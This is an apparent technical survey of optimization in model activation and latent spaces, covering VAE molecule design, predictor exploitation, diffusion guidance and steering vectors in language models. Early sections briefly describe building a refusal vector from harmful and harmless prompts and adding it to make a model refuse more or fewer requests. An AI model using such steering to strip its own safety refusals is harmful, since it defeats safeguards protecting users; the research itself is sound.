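# Does optimizing in activation space push models off their learned data manifold?

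## What it means to optimize inside a model, and to leave the data manifold

Generative models are neural networks that produce new images, molecules or text resembling their training examples. They compute their output using internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers. People usually control a model through its input or by training it further, but they can also change these vectors directly. Chemists search a molecule generator's internal space for points that a second network scores highly. Image generators use guidance, a term that pushes the image towards a text prompt at each step of generation. Language model researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal state to make it refuse more or fewer requests. These techniques are all optimization in a broad sense, because each moves an internal vector in a direction that raises some score.

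However, the rest of the network learned from vectors that real data produced, and these fill only a small part of the space. Researchers call a vector outside that part "off-manifold". Whether the network handles such a vector badly, as they often assume, depends on the technique, how far the vector has moved, and which of several meanings of "off-manifold" is intended.

### The models and their internal vectors

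An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input to a short vector, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that vector. The space of these vectors is the latent space. A plain autoencoder learns only to rebuild its training data, so a latent point picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless, as the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate instead of a single point, a design that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe in detail. The decoder must then rebuild the input x from a random draw z. Training maximizes

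E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for straying from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian. To generate something new, one draws z from the prior and decodes it. *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016) uses a VAE because the noise forces the decoder to learn to decode a wider variety of latent points.

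A diffusion model turns noise into data in many small steps. The opposite process, which gradually buries data in noise, is fixed in advance, and the network learns to reverse it. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler formulas, which Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, set out. A training point lies on the straight line between a data vector z₀ and a noise vector ε:

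z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict the velocity ε − z₀ from z_t and t. Many pairs of data and noise pass through the same z_t, so the network learns the average of their velocities, as *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) notes. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity down to t = 0. At each noise level, the network has trained only on data mixed with that much noise. If a push moves the sample away from such mixtures, the network has to predict a velocity where it had no training examples. Many image generators run this process in the latent space of an autoencoder, which takes less computation than working on pixels.

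Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each one a vector, its embedding. At each position, every layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the current vector. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a normalization and a matrix multiplication turn the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes. The activation space of a layer is the space of vectors it computes. It has 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research. The vectors grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so adding the same vector makes a larger relative change in early layers than in late ones.

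A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for interpreting these activations. Its middle layer is wider than the activation, but training keeps all but a few of its units at zero for any given input. The SAE approximates an activation a as a short sum, a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is the strength of that direction in a. The directions are the SAE's features, and people label them by looking at the texts on which each fᵢ is large. The approximation loses information, so passing an activation through an SAE is a small intervention even if nothing is edited. When Luo's team replaced the activations of Llama 8B with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rose by about 0.20.

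### Steering by adding a vector

The simplest way to change a language model from inside is additive steering:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the natural activation at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token position, so later activations depend on steered earlier ones and the effects accumulate over a long answer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant vector amounts to changing the layer's bias term, which makes steering a very restricted form of fine-tuning.

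Most often v is a difference of means. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define it for a fixed layer and token position: collect activations on a set D₊ of examples with some trait and a set D₋ without it, and take

v = (mean activation on D₊) − (mean activation on D₋).

For a refusal vector, D₊ might contain harmful requests and D₋ harmless ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) built one this way for Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using the activations at the token that ends the user's message.

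If a state h is scored by its projection on v, the product v·h, then v is the gradient of that score and adding αv is exactly one step of gradient ascent, although no search takes place. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the average activation without the trait exactly onto the average activation with it. Anything above 1 extrapolates beyond both groups of examples. In practice, people often set α by its effect on the output. Luo and colleagues observed that the added vector often needs a norm similar to or greater than that of the activation itself, so they express strength as a multiple of the average activation norm.

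### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks flat and smooth when you zoom in far enough, like a curve or a curved sheet. The manifold hypothesis is that real data with D coordinates lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension d. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, attribute this structure to physical constraints. For example, photographs of one object under changing light and camera angle vary in only a few ways, no matter how many pixels they have.

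Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, collect the arguments for the manifold hypothesis. Natural images are sparse in pixel space, since filling in pixels at random will practically never produce one, and smoothly connected, since a natural image remains one after a slight deformation. The success of deep learning also supports the hypothesis, because the number of examples that density estimation requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and networks could hardly learn from the datasets they have if the relevant dimension were the number of pixels. Finally, direct estimates put the dimension of image datasets orders of magnitude below the pixel count. The paper also lists weaker versions of the hypothesis, in which the dimension varies from place to place, the set has sharp points, or the data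 merely concentrate near a manifold.

Direct estimates of dimension are the weakest of these arguments. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common estimators, which compare distances between nearest neighbours, increasingly underestimate the true dimension as it rises. They also prove that dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if the layers are Lipschitz, meaning that each can stretch distances only by a bounded factor. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of nearly every network researchers have examined. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) cites dimension estimates as confirmation that hidden states lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but these problems make that evidence doubtful. A direct test is possible in principle, but according to the survey *Manifold learning*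 (2023) it requires the manifold's dimension, curvature and volume, which are usually unknown.

There is also evidence against the manifold hypothesis in language models. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many token embeddings lie within a given radius of each token. On a manifold, the logarithm of this count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope is the dimension. In all four open models they tested, the slope changed significantly around many tokens. Their result concerns the input embeddings, which are one fixed vector per token, and not the activations in later layers, where steering takes place. For those layers, Schulte and Rügamer observe that a finite set of prompts yields only separate points, which form a set of dimension zero.

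Work on steering needs a looser definition of a manifold. Xu and colleagues assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation lies with high probability within a small distance of some low-dimensional set. The set does not have to be smooth, and "manifold" here means the region where natural activations gather.

### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Even with the looser reading, "off the manifold" means different things in different papers. Mishra and colleagues mean that no prompt produces the state. Luo and colleagues mean that the state is unlike those in a large sample of real activations. Xu and colleagues mean that the state is outside the set from which the model generates valid text.

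A state is *unreachable* if no input to the model produces it exactly. There are countably many possible prompts, and finitely many if the context length is limited, but activation space is continuous, so prompts can produce almost none of its points. One can test reachability empirically by inverting the model, which means searching for a prompt whose activation matches the steered one and checking whether the remaining distance falls to zero. The notion has little use outside language models, because images, unlike text, vary continuously, and a VAE's encoder adds Gaussian noise, which gives every latent point some chance of occurring.

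A *low-density* state lies far from where natural activations concentrate. One can test for this by fitting a surface to real activations and measuring the state's distance from it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight steering paths with such a surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses smaller surfaces, each for one graded concept such as temperature or hue, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The alternative is to model the whole distribution of activations. Luo's team trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream activations, and one can use such a model to estimate how a steered state would have to change to look natural.

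A *badly decoded* state is one that the rest of the network turns into invalid or incoherent output. Researchers can test for this by running the network and inspecting the result, either by parsing a molecule or by grading a text for fluency. Xu and colleagues formalize the idea as a validity function, which assigns each activation a number between 0 and 1 and never rises with distance from the manifold. They therefore assume a link between low density and bad decoding, and their curves for preference (how strongly the model leans towards the target trait) and utility (whether it still does its task) depend on that assumption.

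None of the three properties implies another. Changing the last decimal place of a natural activation gives a state that almost surely no prompt produces, but that state is still as close to natural activations as a state can be, and the output will be the same. A prompt of random characters produces a state that is reachable by definition, but it may lie far from the activations of ordinary text and may lead to nonsense. A poorly trained decoder fails even on encodings of its own training data, which lie in the densest part of the space.

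The remaining case, a low-density state that decodes well, matters most for steering, and Finlayson and colleagues found evidence for it. They injected artificial activations into the middle of several open models and measured how much each later layer lengthened or shortened them. The artificial activations behaved abnormally at first, but after more layers their growth approached that of natural ones. The researchers interpreted this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual states back towards familiar regions. This could explain why language models stay coherent under fairly crude steering. However, the measure is indirect, and a state may return to the wrong familiar region, in which case the model may write fluently about something else.

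### Why the length of a vector is a poor guide

Since the norm of an activation is easy to compute, it is tempting to use it as a check on whether steering has gone too far. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose natural activations follow an isotropic Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, so that every coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The norm is then close to √4096 = 64, give or take 0.7. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at that distance, and almost none near the centre, even though the density is highest there. (This is why a low-density state is better defined by its distance from where activations gather than by the literal value of the density.)

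Adding a unit direction v at a strength of 48, or 0.75 of the norm, moves the coordinate along v from about 0 to about 48, which is 48 standard deviations out. The chance of a natural value that extreme is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. But v is almost perpendicular to a typical activation, so by Pythagoras the norm rises by only about a quarter, from 64 to √(64² + 48²) = 80.

In the ideal Gaussian, a norm of 80 would be enough to detect the change, because it lies more than 20 standard deviations from 64. Checking the norm fails when natural norms vary by a quarter or more from one token to the next, or when someone rescales the steered vector to its original length. Rescaling returns the norm to 64 but leaves the coordinate along v 38 standard deviations from the mean.

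Real activations are not isotropic. In an isotropic Gaussian of this size, the cosine between two random activations would be 0, give or take about 0.016. Schulte and Rügamer found average cosines of about 0.2 between different prompts in Llama and Mistral, and about 0.8 in Pythia. Natural activations share a common component, and they may vary far more in some directions than in others. A shift of 48 units might be ordinary along a high-variance direction. The example shows why a norm check can miss a large departure, but it doesn't estimate how far real steering moves activations.

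Finlayson and colleagues tested whether artificial activations in real models can be distinguished from natural ones by how their length changes in the next layers. Random vectors with natural norms were easy to identify this way. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations were harder, but at many layers they shrank where natural ones grew. At the best layer, the natural activation grew more than the artificial one in 96.5% of pairs for Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% for Llama and 99.7% for OLMo 3 7B. Artificial activations can therefore match the natural distribution in length, mean and covariance and still be distinguishable by how later layers change them.

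This also limits the Fréchet distance, a common measure of realism, because it compares two sets of vectors only by their means and covariances, so Finlayson's matched Gaussian vectors would score well on it. On Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues report a distance of 5.93 between real activations and those from their diffusion model, 6.91 between real activations and SAE reconstructions, and 2.60 between two samples of real activations.

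### Why an optimizer tends to leave

In many applications, the direction of movement comes from a learned scorer, a trained model whose output the optimizer maximizes. The scorer may be a property predictor, a classifier, a reward model (trained on human preferences to score finished outputs) or a value function (which predicts the final reward from an intermediate hidden state). In the basic version of this method, Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a predictor f on the latent vectors of known molecules, moved a latent vector z in the direction that raised f(z), and decoded the result.

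A scorer's output is the true quality plus an error. Training makes the error small where there were examples, but elsewhere it is unconstrained and may be positive or negative. A maximizer looks for points with high scores, and a point can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the candidate with the top score has an expected error of about 3.2σ. With a million candidates, it is about 4.9σ. The larger search raises the top score without finding a better candidate. This is an example of over-optimization, in which the score rises while the true quality stalls or falls.

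Geometry also gives a reason for the search to move away from the data. At a point on a d-dimensional manifold in D dimensions, examples determine the scorer's slope along d directions. No data constrain the slope in the other D − d directions, so it depends on accidents of initialization and training. Gradient ascent follows the slopes in all D directions at once. If d were 100, D were 4,096, and the slopes were of similar size in every direction, about 98% of the squared length of the first step would come from movement off the manifold.

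The strength of these tendencies varies with the scorer and the length of the search. A few small steps may improve the true quality before the scorer's errors outweigh the gains, and a penalty on distance from the data keeps the search closer to it. Some scorers also give high scores less readily far from the data. For their main search, Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues used a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 molecules. In its usual form, this statistical model returns to an average prediction far from its examples, so the search gains little by going there. But this limits only the scorer's errors. The decoder is a separate network with its own unreliable regions, so a latent point with an accurate score may still decode to an invalid molecule.

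## Molecule design: latent points that decode to invalid molecules

Bad decoding is easy to measure in molecule design, because RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, can check whether a generated structure obeys the rules of chemical bonding. In a decade of work on the problem, researchers have identified two distinct failures. A latent search may return an invalid molecule because the decoder fails, or a valid molecule that is much worse than its score indicates because the scorer fails.

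### From strings to a searchable space

Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues represented molecules as SMILES strings, which describe chemical structures as lines of text. Ethanol is CCO, and acetic acid is CC(=O)O, where the parentheses enclose a side branch and the equals sign marks a double bond. Matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. A single wrong character can make the string invalid by leaving a ring open or giving a carbon atom five bonds.

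The team trained two VAEs on such strings. One used 108,000 very small molecules from the QM9 dataset and had a 156-dimensional latent space. The other used 250,000 drug-like molecules from the ZINC database and had a 196-dimensional latent space. The decoder outputs one character at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the latent vector and the characters so far. The same latent point can therefore decode to a different string at each attempt, and some of these strings may be valid and others not.

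The property predictor served mainly to organize the latent space. The team trained it together with the autoencoder, and molecules with high values of a property gathered in one region. The main search used the Gaussian process to maximize 5 × QED − SAS, where QED is a formula for drug-likeness and SAS estimates how hard a molecule is to make. The search started from molecules in the bottom tenth on this measure and consistently ended at higher percentiles than random sampling or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines molecules directly.

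Researchers usually run such a search as Bayesian optimization, a method for objectives that are impractical to evaluate many times. A Gaussian process fitted to the molecules scored so far predicts the score at any latent point and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into one number. The search decodes and scores the point where this number is highest, refits the Gaussian process with the new result, and repeats.

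### Dead areas

The share of decoded strings that were valid ranged from 70% to below 1%, and the team used RDKit to discard the invalid ones. They expected the latent space of a plain autoencoder to contain large "dead areas", whose points decode to invalid strings, and chose a VAE to shrink these areas.

A VAE only partly removes latent points that decode to invalid molecules. During training, it adds noise to each molecule's encoding, so the decoder learns from a small cloud of points around it. The KL term packs these clouds closer together, but no term in the objective evaluates the decoder's output between them. The KL term also trades off against accurate reconstruction, so the clouds may not fill the prior evenly.

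Gómez-Bombarelli's team picked 5,000 random latent points from the finished models and decoded each one up to 1,000 times. In the ZINC model, 26.1% of the points still never produced a valid molecule, and in the QM9 model 20.7% never did. This test is lenient, because a point whose strings are valid only 0.5% of the time would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid molecule.

An optimizer can produce a much higher share of invalid molecules than random sampling from the prior, because the prior does not confine it. In *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) ran Bayesian optimization on a SMILES VAE with different bounds on the search space. The decoded strings were valid 22% of the time with a bound of 5 and about 1% of the time with bounds of 10 and 15. If a bound of 5 lets each coordinate range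 from −5 to 5, a random point in that box is about 2.9 times as far from the origin as a typical draw from the prior, whatever the dimension. For a bound of 10, it is 5.8 times as far.

### Testing the explanation and constraining the search

In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) tested whether distance from the training data causes the invalid output. They added noise of about 1%, 10% or 50% to the latent vectors of training molecules and, for comparison, collected points that Bayesian optimization had selected. Each set held 50 points, and they decoded every point 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew and was lowest for the points from Bayesian optimization.

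The noise experiment is good evidence that moving away from the encodings is enough to make the decoder produce invalid molecules. The evidence that the optimizer moves away from them is less direct. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato inferred that the optimizer's points lie farthest from the data because they rarely decoded to valid molecules, but this assumes the explanation they were testing. Notin's team later found that validity collapsed as the search space widened, which makes the inference more plausible.

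Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato also noticed that the decoder produced methane too often far from the data. Methane in SMILES is the single letter C, the most common character in the notation, so a C followed by the end of the string is a likely output when the latent vector carries no useful information. Since methane is a valid molecule, a simple count of valid outputs would treat these cases as successes. They therefore counted only valid strings of about five characters or more, which they called "drug-like", though they warned that a string that short is hardly a drug.

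The usual acquisition function may itself draw the search away from the data. Expected improvement is

EI(z) = E[max(0, f(z) − η)],

where f(z) is the uncertain score at z and η is the best score so far. A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its examples, and larger uncertainty raises the expected improvement even where the predicted score is only average. Boyar and Takeuchi (2023), in *Latent Space Bayesian Optimization with Latent Data Augmentation for Enhanced Exploration*, describe this as a mismatch of aims, because a VAE generates well from dense regions while exploration heads for sparse ones.

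Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato added a constraint C(z), which holds if z decodes successfully in a large enough share of attempts. The search then maximizes f(z) subject to Pr(C(z)) ≥ 1 − δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence the user requires. Their acquisition function, expected improvement with constraints, is

EIC(z) = EI(z) · Pr(C(z)).

A point with a promising score but little chance of decoding to a valid molecule now gets a low value. If no point yet meets the required confidence, the search maximizes only Pr(C(z)) until it finds the feasible region.

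A Bayesian neural network estimated the probability that a latent point would decode well. The researchers trained it on 117,440 good points, taken from the training molecules, and an equal number of bad points, sampled at random from their VAE's 56-dimensional latent space. They counted a point as good if more than 20% of its decodings were drug-like by their definition.

They compared the two methods on ZINC over 20 rounds of 50 points. With the constraint, more than 80% of the latent points decoded to drug-like molecules, compared with less than 5% without it. But the constrained search found only slightly more distinct new molecules, possibly because it often decoded the same molecule again. On the other hand, many strings from the unconstrained search barely passed the length cutoff and may have been fragments of failed decodings.

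In these experiments, the constrained search avoided latent points that decode to invalid molecules and also found molecules that scored better. When the objective was QED alone, the average new molecule scored at the 79th percentile of the training data with the constraint and the 11th without it. On a composite objective that rewards logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, the average was at the 92nd percentile with the constraint and the 36th without it.

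### Valid molecules with undeserved scores

A validity constraint doesn't correct errors in the score. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato also searched for solar-cell materials, using a neural network trained on 200,000 molecules to predict how efficiently a molecule converts light into power. The new molecules averaged above the 90th percentile, but that figure came from the same network. Kajino (2023) points out that researchers often evaluate such methods with a predictor instead of measuring the true property, because measuring it may require laboratory work. An optimizer that exploits the predictor's errors will then appear to succeed.

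Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, designed a way to detect such exploitation. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and repeat the experiment. It uses three datasets of molecules tested against the proteins DRD2, EGFR and JAK2. For each dataset, the researchers train three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active:

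- the optimization model, trained on one half of the data, whose score the generator maximizes;
- the model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- the data control, trained on the other half.

All three scorers predict the same property with similar accuracy, so a truly active molecule should score well on each of them. But the optimized score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. This happened with a particle swarm, which searches a latent space, and also with a genetic algorithm and a text generator, which do not. A scorer's errors can therefore produce bad results even when the optimizer never enters latent regions that decode to invalid molecules.

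Langevin and colleagues showed that disagreement between classifiers about ordinary molecules may be enough to explain the generated molecules' low control scores, without the generators having found unusual molecules that fool one classifier. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants, and found that the classifiers already disagreed about these molecules. For EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. During generation, the control scores never fell below the range that this initial disagreement predicts. The datasets were also small, with at most 842 molecules and as few as 40 active ones.

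They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, one with a new dataset and one with JAK2 and a random forest less prone to overfitting. The same three generators now produced almost no gap. If this explanation is right, much of the earlier gap comes from picking the molecules that a noisy predictor scores highest, and it would appear even with molecules from the training distribution. Langevin and colleagues do not rule out that generators also exploit errors in other ways. Classifiers that make the same errors can agree on a bad molecule, and even in the new tasks some generated molecules were chemically poor, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing bonds between sulphur atoms.

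Control models are unnecessary when the true score is known. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) replaced laboratory tests with a fixed neural network that assigns a true value to any molecule. They trained predictors on a small sample of these values, generated molecules that the predictors scored highly, and looked up the true values. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had performed excellently in ordinary tests. The researchers expect the problem to be worse when a molecule must meet several targets at once, because no training molecule meets them all and the predictors have to extrapolate. Distance from the data then matters for the scorer as well as the decoder. The experiment's weakness is that an artificial network may be easier or harder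 to predict than real biology.

Sometimes optimization produces poor molecules because the objective is wrong, even though the score is correct. Notin and colleagues used a junction tree VAE, whose outputs are always valid, and moved its latent vectors by gradient ascent towards a high "penalized logP", which is logP with deductions for large rings and difficult synthesis. The best molecules scored 23.7 on average across runs, but when the ten best from every run were pooled, only 1% passed filters that reject unstable, reactive or hard-to-make compounds. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato had already noted that maximizing logP makes no chemical sense, since a drug needs a moderate value. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* uses the term "false validity" for molecules that a program can parse but that contain unstable or undesirable parts.

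### What each remedy repairs

The most direct way to prevent invalid output is to build chemical rules into the decoder. In a grammar VAE, the decoder chooses among grammar rules instead of single characters, so parentheses always match, but ring closures and bond counts need further rules. A junction tree VAE takes fragments such as rings from a fixed list, arranges them in a tree and joins them into a molecule. In SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES notation, every sequence of symbols gives a molecule with permitted bonds.

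Junction trees and SELFIES eliminate invalid output, but they don't correct the scorer's errors. They also remove a useful warning sign, because a SMILES decoder often produces a broken string from a bad latent point, whereas these decoders produce a valid molecule that may be useless. The junction tree VAE's 1% pass rate is an example.

Another approach is to train the decoder on chemical rules, so that points further from each encoding still decode to valid molecules. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) does this for three-dimensional structures with TopVAE, which also adds bonds where a molecule would otherwise fall apart. The test was to encode molecules, add noise half as large as the spread of the latent vectors, and decode the result. On QM9, the noise reduced the share of stable, connected molecules from 99.8% to 2.3% for an earlier VAE and from 100% to 66.2%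 for TopVAE. On larger, drug-like molecules, TopVAE's share fell from 96.0% to 3.3%, so latent regions that decode to invalid molecules remain a serious problem at realistic molecule sizes.

In the same paper, a diffusion model trained on the latent vectors of the earlier VAE produces valid, connected molecules 98.3% of the time on QM9, even though moderate noise makes the VAE's decoder fail almost completely. This is probably because the diffusion model learned where the encodings lie and places its samples there. A decoder with large regions that decode to invalid molecules can still work well if the process that chooses latent points avoids those regions.

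Notin and colleagues steer the search away from dead areas by estimating the decoder's own uncertainty. They run many slightly different versions of the decoder by randomly switching off some of its units, and compute

M(z) = H(average of p(x|z,θ) over θ) − average of H(p(x|z,θ)) over θ.

θ is the weights of one version, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. M(z) is zero when all versions spread their probability over the same few molecules, because the two terms are then equal, and large when each version puts most of its probability on a different molecule. The search rejects points where M(z) exceeds a threshold set from the training data.

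Using decoder uncertainty raised the share of valid strings from 22% to 33% at a search bound of 5, from 1% to 11% at a bound of 10, and from 1% to 5% at a bound of 15. Rejecting points with low density under the prior gave 30%, 3% and 1%. In a separate task with arithmetic expressions, the density filter didn't help (76% valid, against 77% without it), while decoder uncertainty raised validity to 98%. Density under the prior therefore predicts bad decoding poorly, at least in these models.

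With the junction tree VAE, filtering by decoder uncertainty raised the share of top molecules passing the quality filters from 1% to 89%, and filtering by density raised it to 82%. The uncertainty filter let the search reach higher scores. The best molecule that passed scored 7.7 with that filter, compared with 3.0 with the density filter. Both methods improve quality by keeping the search out of regions where the decoder assembles strange molecules, and neither corrects a property predictor.

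Weighted retraining updates the VAE after each round of the search, using a dataset that includes the newly scored molecules and gives more weight to higher-scoring ones. This gives the decoder more examples in promising regions that used to be sparse, which addresses the dead areas. Retraining helps with the scorer's errors only if the new scores are real measurements. If they come from a faulty predictor, retraining fills the latent space with molecules that the predictor overrates.

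Local search reduces both failures by keeping the moves short, much as some steering methods keep activations near natural ones. According to *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (2026), the method LOL-BO introduced trust regions to latent search. The search must stay for a while inside these small regions around good molecules. Both the decoder and the scorer have training examples near known molecules. However, a local search may miss better molecules further away.

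Several measures address the exploitation of predictors, but none makes the decoder more reliable. A conservative scorer can subtract a multiple of the predictor's uncertainty from its score, so that a candidate ranks highly only if the data support it. Bayesian optimization deliberately favours uncertain points, which makes sense when a real measurement follows and corrects the error, but is dangerous when candidates are judged only by their predicted scores. Renz's team suggested stopping the search once the control scores stop rising, which requires holding back a large part of the data for the control model. Langevin and colleagues made their JAK2 classifiers more cautious by doubling the number of decision trees to 200 and requiring at least three molecules behind each tree's prediction.

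### Where latent-space search stands

By 2025 many latent searches used a SELFIES VAE, which made invalid strings a smaller concern. But predictors fitted in latent space are still often inaccurate. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (Moss, Ober and Diethe, 2025) gives two reasons. The encoder can place similar molecules far apart, so the score may change abruptly between neighbouring latent points. One latent point can also decode to several molecules, so it may have several true scores.

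Boyar and Takeuchi add a third reason, which they call latent inconsistency. Decoding a latent point z and encoding the resulting molecule often gives a different point. The search then records the molecule's score at z, although the encoder would place that molecule elsewhere. In a VAE trained on images of handwritten digits, the shift was larger in low-density regions, and repeated decoding and encoding moved many points towards the dense centre. Boyar and Takeuchi restrict the search to points that return to the same place, and train the VAE to have more of them. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) sets a related standard for steering along a fixed direction in latent space, which is that the direction must change the decoded molecules in a meaningful way and not just raise the predicted score in latent space.

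Moss and colleagues also criticize most methods for searching a box around the origin in the belief that the centre is safe. In the 128-dimensional VAE they examined, 95% of a sample of 5,000 training encodings lay in a spherical shell 0.06 thick, much as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrate in a thin shell. The centre is therefore almost empty, and no box can isolate the shell.

Their method, COWBOYS, fits the Gaussian process to the molecules themselves, comparing them by the structural features they share. It then draws latent points from

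p(z | improvement) ∝ Pr(f(h(z)) > f*) · p(z),

where h(z) is the most likely molecule for z, f* is the best score so far and p(z) is the prior. The first factor favours molecules that the Gaussian process expects to beat the record, and the second keeps z where the prior has its mass. To sample from this distribution, the method repeatedly proposes √(1 − β²)·z + β·ε, with ε a fresh draw from the prior and β between 0 and 1. If z lies in the shell, the proposal almost certainly does too, because its expected squared length is (1 − β²)d + β²d = d in d dimensions.

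On a benchmark of 25 molecule design tasks with 300 evaluations each, COWBOYS had the highest average score in 19, although many of the margins were within one standard deviation. One exception was plain logP, where a Bayesian search through the VAE's latent space averaged 19.5 against 10.7 for COWBOYS. That fits the earlier results with penalized logP, which an optimizer can raise to extreme values by moving far from the data. In a separate comparison, searches that did not retrain their VAE did not match COWBOYS even when they ran for 4,000 steps instead of 100. COWBOYS cannot yet handle tens of thousands of evaluations, because its Gaussian process would need too much computation.

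Whether to search a latent space at all depends on the task and the budget. *Generative Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Scalable Batch Evaluations* (2025) notes that VAE-based generators often do worse than the alternatives when a molecule must satisfy several objectives. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, which studies searches limited to a few dozen scored candidates, describes genetic algorithms on molecular graphs as highly competitive at larger budgets. These algorithms edit molecules directly, so they have no decoder that can fail, but in Renz's experiment one of them raised its score without a matching rise in the controls.

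## Image generation: what strong guidance does to a sample

No program can decide whether an image is valid the way RDKit can for a molecule, so researchers judge guided images by eye or with statistical scores. This makes it harder to tell whether a bad result comes from the scorer, the generator or the strength of the guidance.

Early work showed that the scorer causes part of the problem. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used gradient ascent on pixels and evolutionary search to find images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class. Many of the results looked like noise or abstract patterns to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, in some cases with more than 99% confidence. The classifier had been trained only on photographs, so its training didn't constrain its output on images like these.

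In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues moved the search into the latent space of an image generator. The optimizer changed the generator's input vector, and the classifier scored the resulting picture. The pictures looked much more natural because the generator produces few images that resemble noise. As with junction trees in molecule design, this improves the output without correcting the model that scores it.

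At every step of generation in a diffusion model, guidance supplies the scorer's push, while the denoising network pulls the sample towards natural images. The guidance scale sets the balance between them.

### From a classifier to classifier-free guidance

Many diffusion models predict the noise in an image instead of a velocity. They train on noisy images

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x₀ is a real image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. The predicted noise, divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t), estimates the score ∇log p(x_t). This is the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest.

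To generate an image of class c, the sampler needs the score of the noisy images of that class. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

∇log p(x_t|c) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(c|x_t).

The first term comes from an unconditional diffusion model and the second from a classifier trained on noisy images. Classifier guidance multiplies the second term by a scale w. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, show how classifier-free guidance (CFG) follows from this. Rearranging Bayes' rule expresses the classifier's gradient as the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a separate classifier is unnecessary. In terms of predicted noise, the guided prediction is

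ε_w = ε_∅ + w(ε_c − ε_∅),

where ε_c is the prediction with the prompt and ε_∅ is the prediction without it. One network supplies both, because training leaves out the prompt for a random share of the examples, typically about 10%.

At w = 0 the formula returns the unconditional prediction, which does not depend on the prompt, and at w = 1 it returns the conditional prediction. Scales between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and scales above 1 extrapolate past the conditional prediction. At w = 7.5, the guided prediction lies past it by 6.5 times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. The network did not learn to make such predictions, and the next step starts from the result. Text-to-image models nevertheless use scales of about 5 to 30, according to *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024), because images generated at w = 1 follow the prompt too loosely.

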